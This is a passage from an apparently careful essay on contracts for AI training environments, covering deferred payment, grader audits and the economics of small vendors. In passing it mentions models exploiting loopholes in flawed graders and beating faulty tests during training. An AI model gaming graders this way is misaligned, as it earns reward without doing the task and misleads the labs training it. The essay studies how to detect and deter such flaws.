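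Even a neutral test would miss loopholes that only a stronger model can exploit. It would also encourage vendors to write tasks that resemble the agreed benchmark, and those tasks might do little to improve the lab's model.

### Withholding payment

If a lab delays payment and finds a flaw in the meantime, it can withhold the money instead of having to recover it. *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012), written in response to cases of foreign suppliers adulterating their products, compares deferred payment with inspection. Under deferred payment, the buyer pays after a set period, and only if its customers haven't discovered any adulteration. Under inspection, the buyer pays immediately if the product passes. Babich and Tang show that deferred payment can deter adulteration completely, but inspection can't.

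Applied to training tasks, the result depends heavily on how often labs trace flaws. Suppose careful work costs $1,000 per task and careless work costs $400, as in the running example. The lab pays a price $P$ after $T$ quarters unless it has proved that the batch was careless, which happens with probability $F$ if it was. With $d$ as today's value of a dollar next quarter, careful work pays better if

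$$d^T P F \geq 600$$

Waiting longer gives the lab more time to find flaws, but also makes the payment worth less to the vendor. Suppose $d$ is 0.95 and the lab has a 10% chance each quarter of tracing a careless batch it hasn't already traced. The table shows how long the lab would have to wait.

| Price per task | Shortest wait that deters careless work | Careful vendor's profit in today's money |
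|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5 quarters | $548 |
| $1,800 | 6 quarters | $323 |
| $1,600 | 8 quarters | $61 |
| $1,500 | no wait is long enough | |

This contract gives vendors too little reason to be careful if too many flaws go untraced. If the lab can never trace more than a quarter of careless batches, a careless vendor selling at $2,000 saves $600 and loses at most $500 on average, however long the lab waits. Wrong accusations also weaken the incentive. If the lab wrongly blames 10% of careful batches within five quarters, careful work raises the vendor's chance of payment by only 31 percentage points, which is no longer enough to make care worthwhile at $2,000.

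The lab would also have a reason to knowingly make false accusations, because it decides whether a flaw has appeared and keeps the money if one has. An independent account holder and a neutral auditor could prevent this. Without them, a vendor would have to trust the lab about as much as the lab now has to trust the vendor. Once the period ends and the lab has paid, the lab bears the loss from any later flaws, as it does after a replacement clause expires.

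In Babich and Tang's model, the choice between deferred payment and inspection depends on the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy, the buyer's liability for bad products, the difference in production cost between good and bad products, and the difference between the buyer's and supplier's financing rates relative to how fast customers find defects. Several of these favour inspection when a lab buys tasks. A cheap audit finds most tests that reject correct work, the damage from a flaw can exceed the price of the task, and a start-up vendor probably pays more to borrow than a large lab. Babich and Tang conclude that deferred payment is better when the incentive to adulterate or the consequences of adulteration are low.

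They also found that combining inspection with delayed payment never works better than using one of them alone. That may not be true of training tasks, which have more than one kind of flaw. A lab could inspect tasks for tests that reject correct work, and withhold payment in case training exposes a loophole.

A lab may not need to withhold the full payment. Rui and Lai (2015), in *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk*, found that the best contract may defer all or only part of the payment, depending on how severe the moral hazard is and how quickly information accumulates. If the lab in the example could trace 80% of careless batches within two quarters, withholding about $830 per task would be enough.

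### Paying for audited accuracy

All these contracts work better if the vendor's payment depends on errors in the grader instead of on the lab's trained model. An auditor can examine the grader as delivered, the vendor can repeat the audit, and the result doesn't depend on the learning rate or on other vendors' tasks. Auditing one batch also provides hundreds of observations, compared with only one from an expensive training run.

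For example, the contract could let an auditor examine a random sample of 200 tasks and cut the price if more than 30 have a proven error. A vendor with flaws in 10% of its tasks would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one with flaws in 20% would pass about 4% of the time. At the model costs in the SWE-Gym audit, examining 200 tasks would cost about $260, plus reviewers' time on disputed cases. Because the price cut applies to the whole batch, the lab can penalize a careless vendor without finding every flaw.

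The contract would have to specify which model searches for flaws and for how long. In Rajan's trials, a newer Claude model beat far more of the same tests than an older one. A vendor that agreed to an audit by the "best available" model would therefore bear the risk that future models find more flaws. Naming one model in the contract would shift that risk to the lab.

A measure that is easy to enforce can still be a poor measure of harm. Egashira and colleagues' narrower arithmetic grader made fewer mistakes than the original but did more damage in training. A vendor paid by error count would also concentrate on the errors the auditor can find. A lab could reduce this problem by including some attempts from its own training runs in the audit, since these reveal errors that nobody predicted. But it would then have to show those attempts to an outsider, and labs that guard their training methods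 may not want to.

### The terms that are public

A search for contract terms from 2025 and 2026 found no agreement for training tasks that sets a maximum flaw rate, guarantees an improvement or delays payment until after training. Private contracts may well include such terms.

The only OpenAI terms the search found concern security. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, part of its supplier agreements, require a formal security programme. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* require subcontractors to submit a staffing plan 15 days before they start and to report changes within 24 hours. People on the plan may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval. These rules may not apply to firms that sell training tasks. Similar rules for those firms would protect a lab's secrets but make it harder for the lab to learn about a vendor from its other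 customers.

The clearest public promise from a vendor is about difficulty. In *Environments for post-training, at scale*, Labelbox offers to verify its tasks and adjust them to the customer's "pass@k targets", which are targets for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This matches what Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for. A lab can check whether a task meets the target before paying, but a task that meets it can still reward wrong answers.

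METR's published rules for tasks that measure models come closer to a quality clause. Its testers keep a timing log, save their work at regular intervals and complete a review form, which gives METR some proof that they checked the task. But the task's author and the tester can split the bounty, so the tester may have a financial interest in getting the task accepted.

The usual remedy may be to throw bad tasks away. In *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W warns vendors that a broken environment can ruin a training run and writes, "I have to throw your stuff away". According to seanzcai, by January 2026 many top labs had come to prefer raw data, such as records of how professionals work, because environments from newer vendors were still poor. A lab that buys raw data has to build its own graders instead of trusting a vendor's.

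### Few buyers, small vendors

One could argue that this market doesn't need formal warranties. Most specialist vendors have one to three customers, so a lab can punish bad work by ordering elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic sometimes advises new vendors on how to build environments, and believe it has built a platform to deal with them. These close relationships could let a lab see how a vendor works and raise problems informally. A legal claim over a few hundred tasks would hardly be worth the trouble for either company.

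This is probably how the market mostly works, and it should be reasonably effective against flaws that labs can find. It is less effective with vendors that don't expect to last long. Most specialists are young firms with little funding, and andersonbcdefg, citing Scale AI, writes that even the larger data business "can collapse overnight". The quality premium needed to keep a vendor careful rises steeply when the vendor expects to lose its customer soon.

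Evidence from German garages supports this concern. Using data from undercover tests by the country's automobile association, Rasch and Waibel found that garages had a stronger incentive to overcharge if they were in financial trouble or cared little about their reputation. A start-up vendor that is running out of money may similarly need this quarter's payment more than an order next year.

Losing any one lab as a customer hurts a large vendor less than a small one. Mercor, for example, still attracted investors after losing Meta. But a company of that size could pay a large warranty claim, while a start-up with fewer than 20 employees may have no money left by the time the lab discovers a flaw.

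Founders' personal reputations may partly make up for a firm's short history. seanzcai observes that the environment companies that won contracts immediately often had founders who had recently been researchers. Such founders may want to work at a lab again or start another company, so damage to their reputation could hurt them beyond their present firm. A lab can also use their reputation to judge them before the first delivery.

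Withholding payment protects the lab even if the vendor goes bankrupt, but young firms are the least able to wait for the money. If the first payment came after five quarters, a vendor that made 1,000 careful tasks a quarter at a cost of $1,000 each would have to spend $5 million before receiving it. If the lab could trace 80% of careless batches within two quarters, it could instead pay $1,000 per task on delivery, which would cover the vendor's costs, and withhold the other $1,000. Few labs are likely to detect that many by watching their trained models, so payment of the withheld half would have to depend on an audit of the graders.
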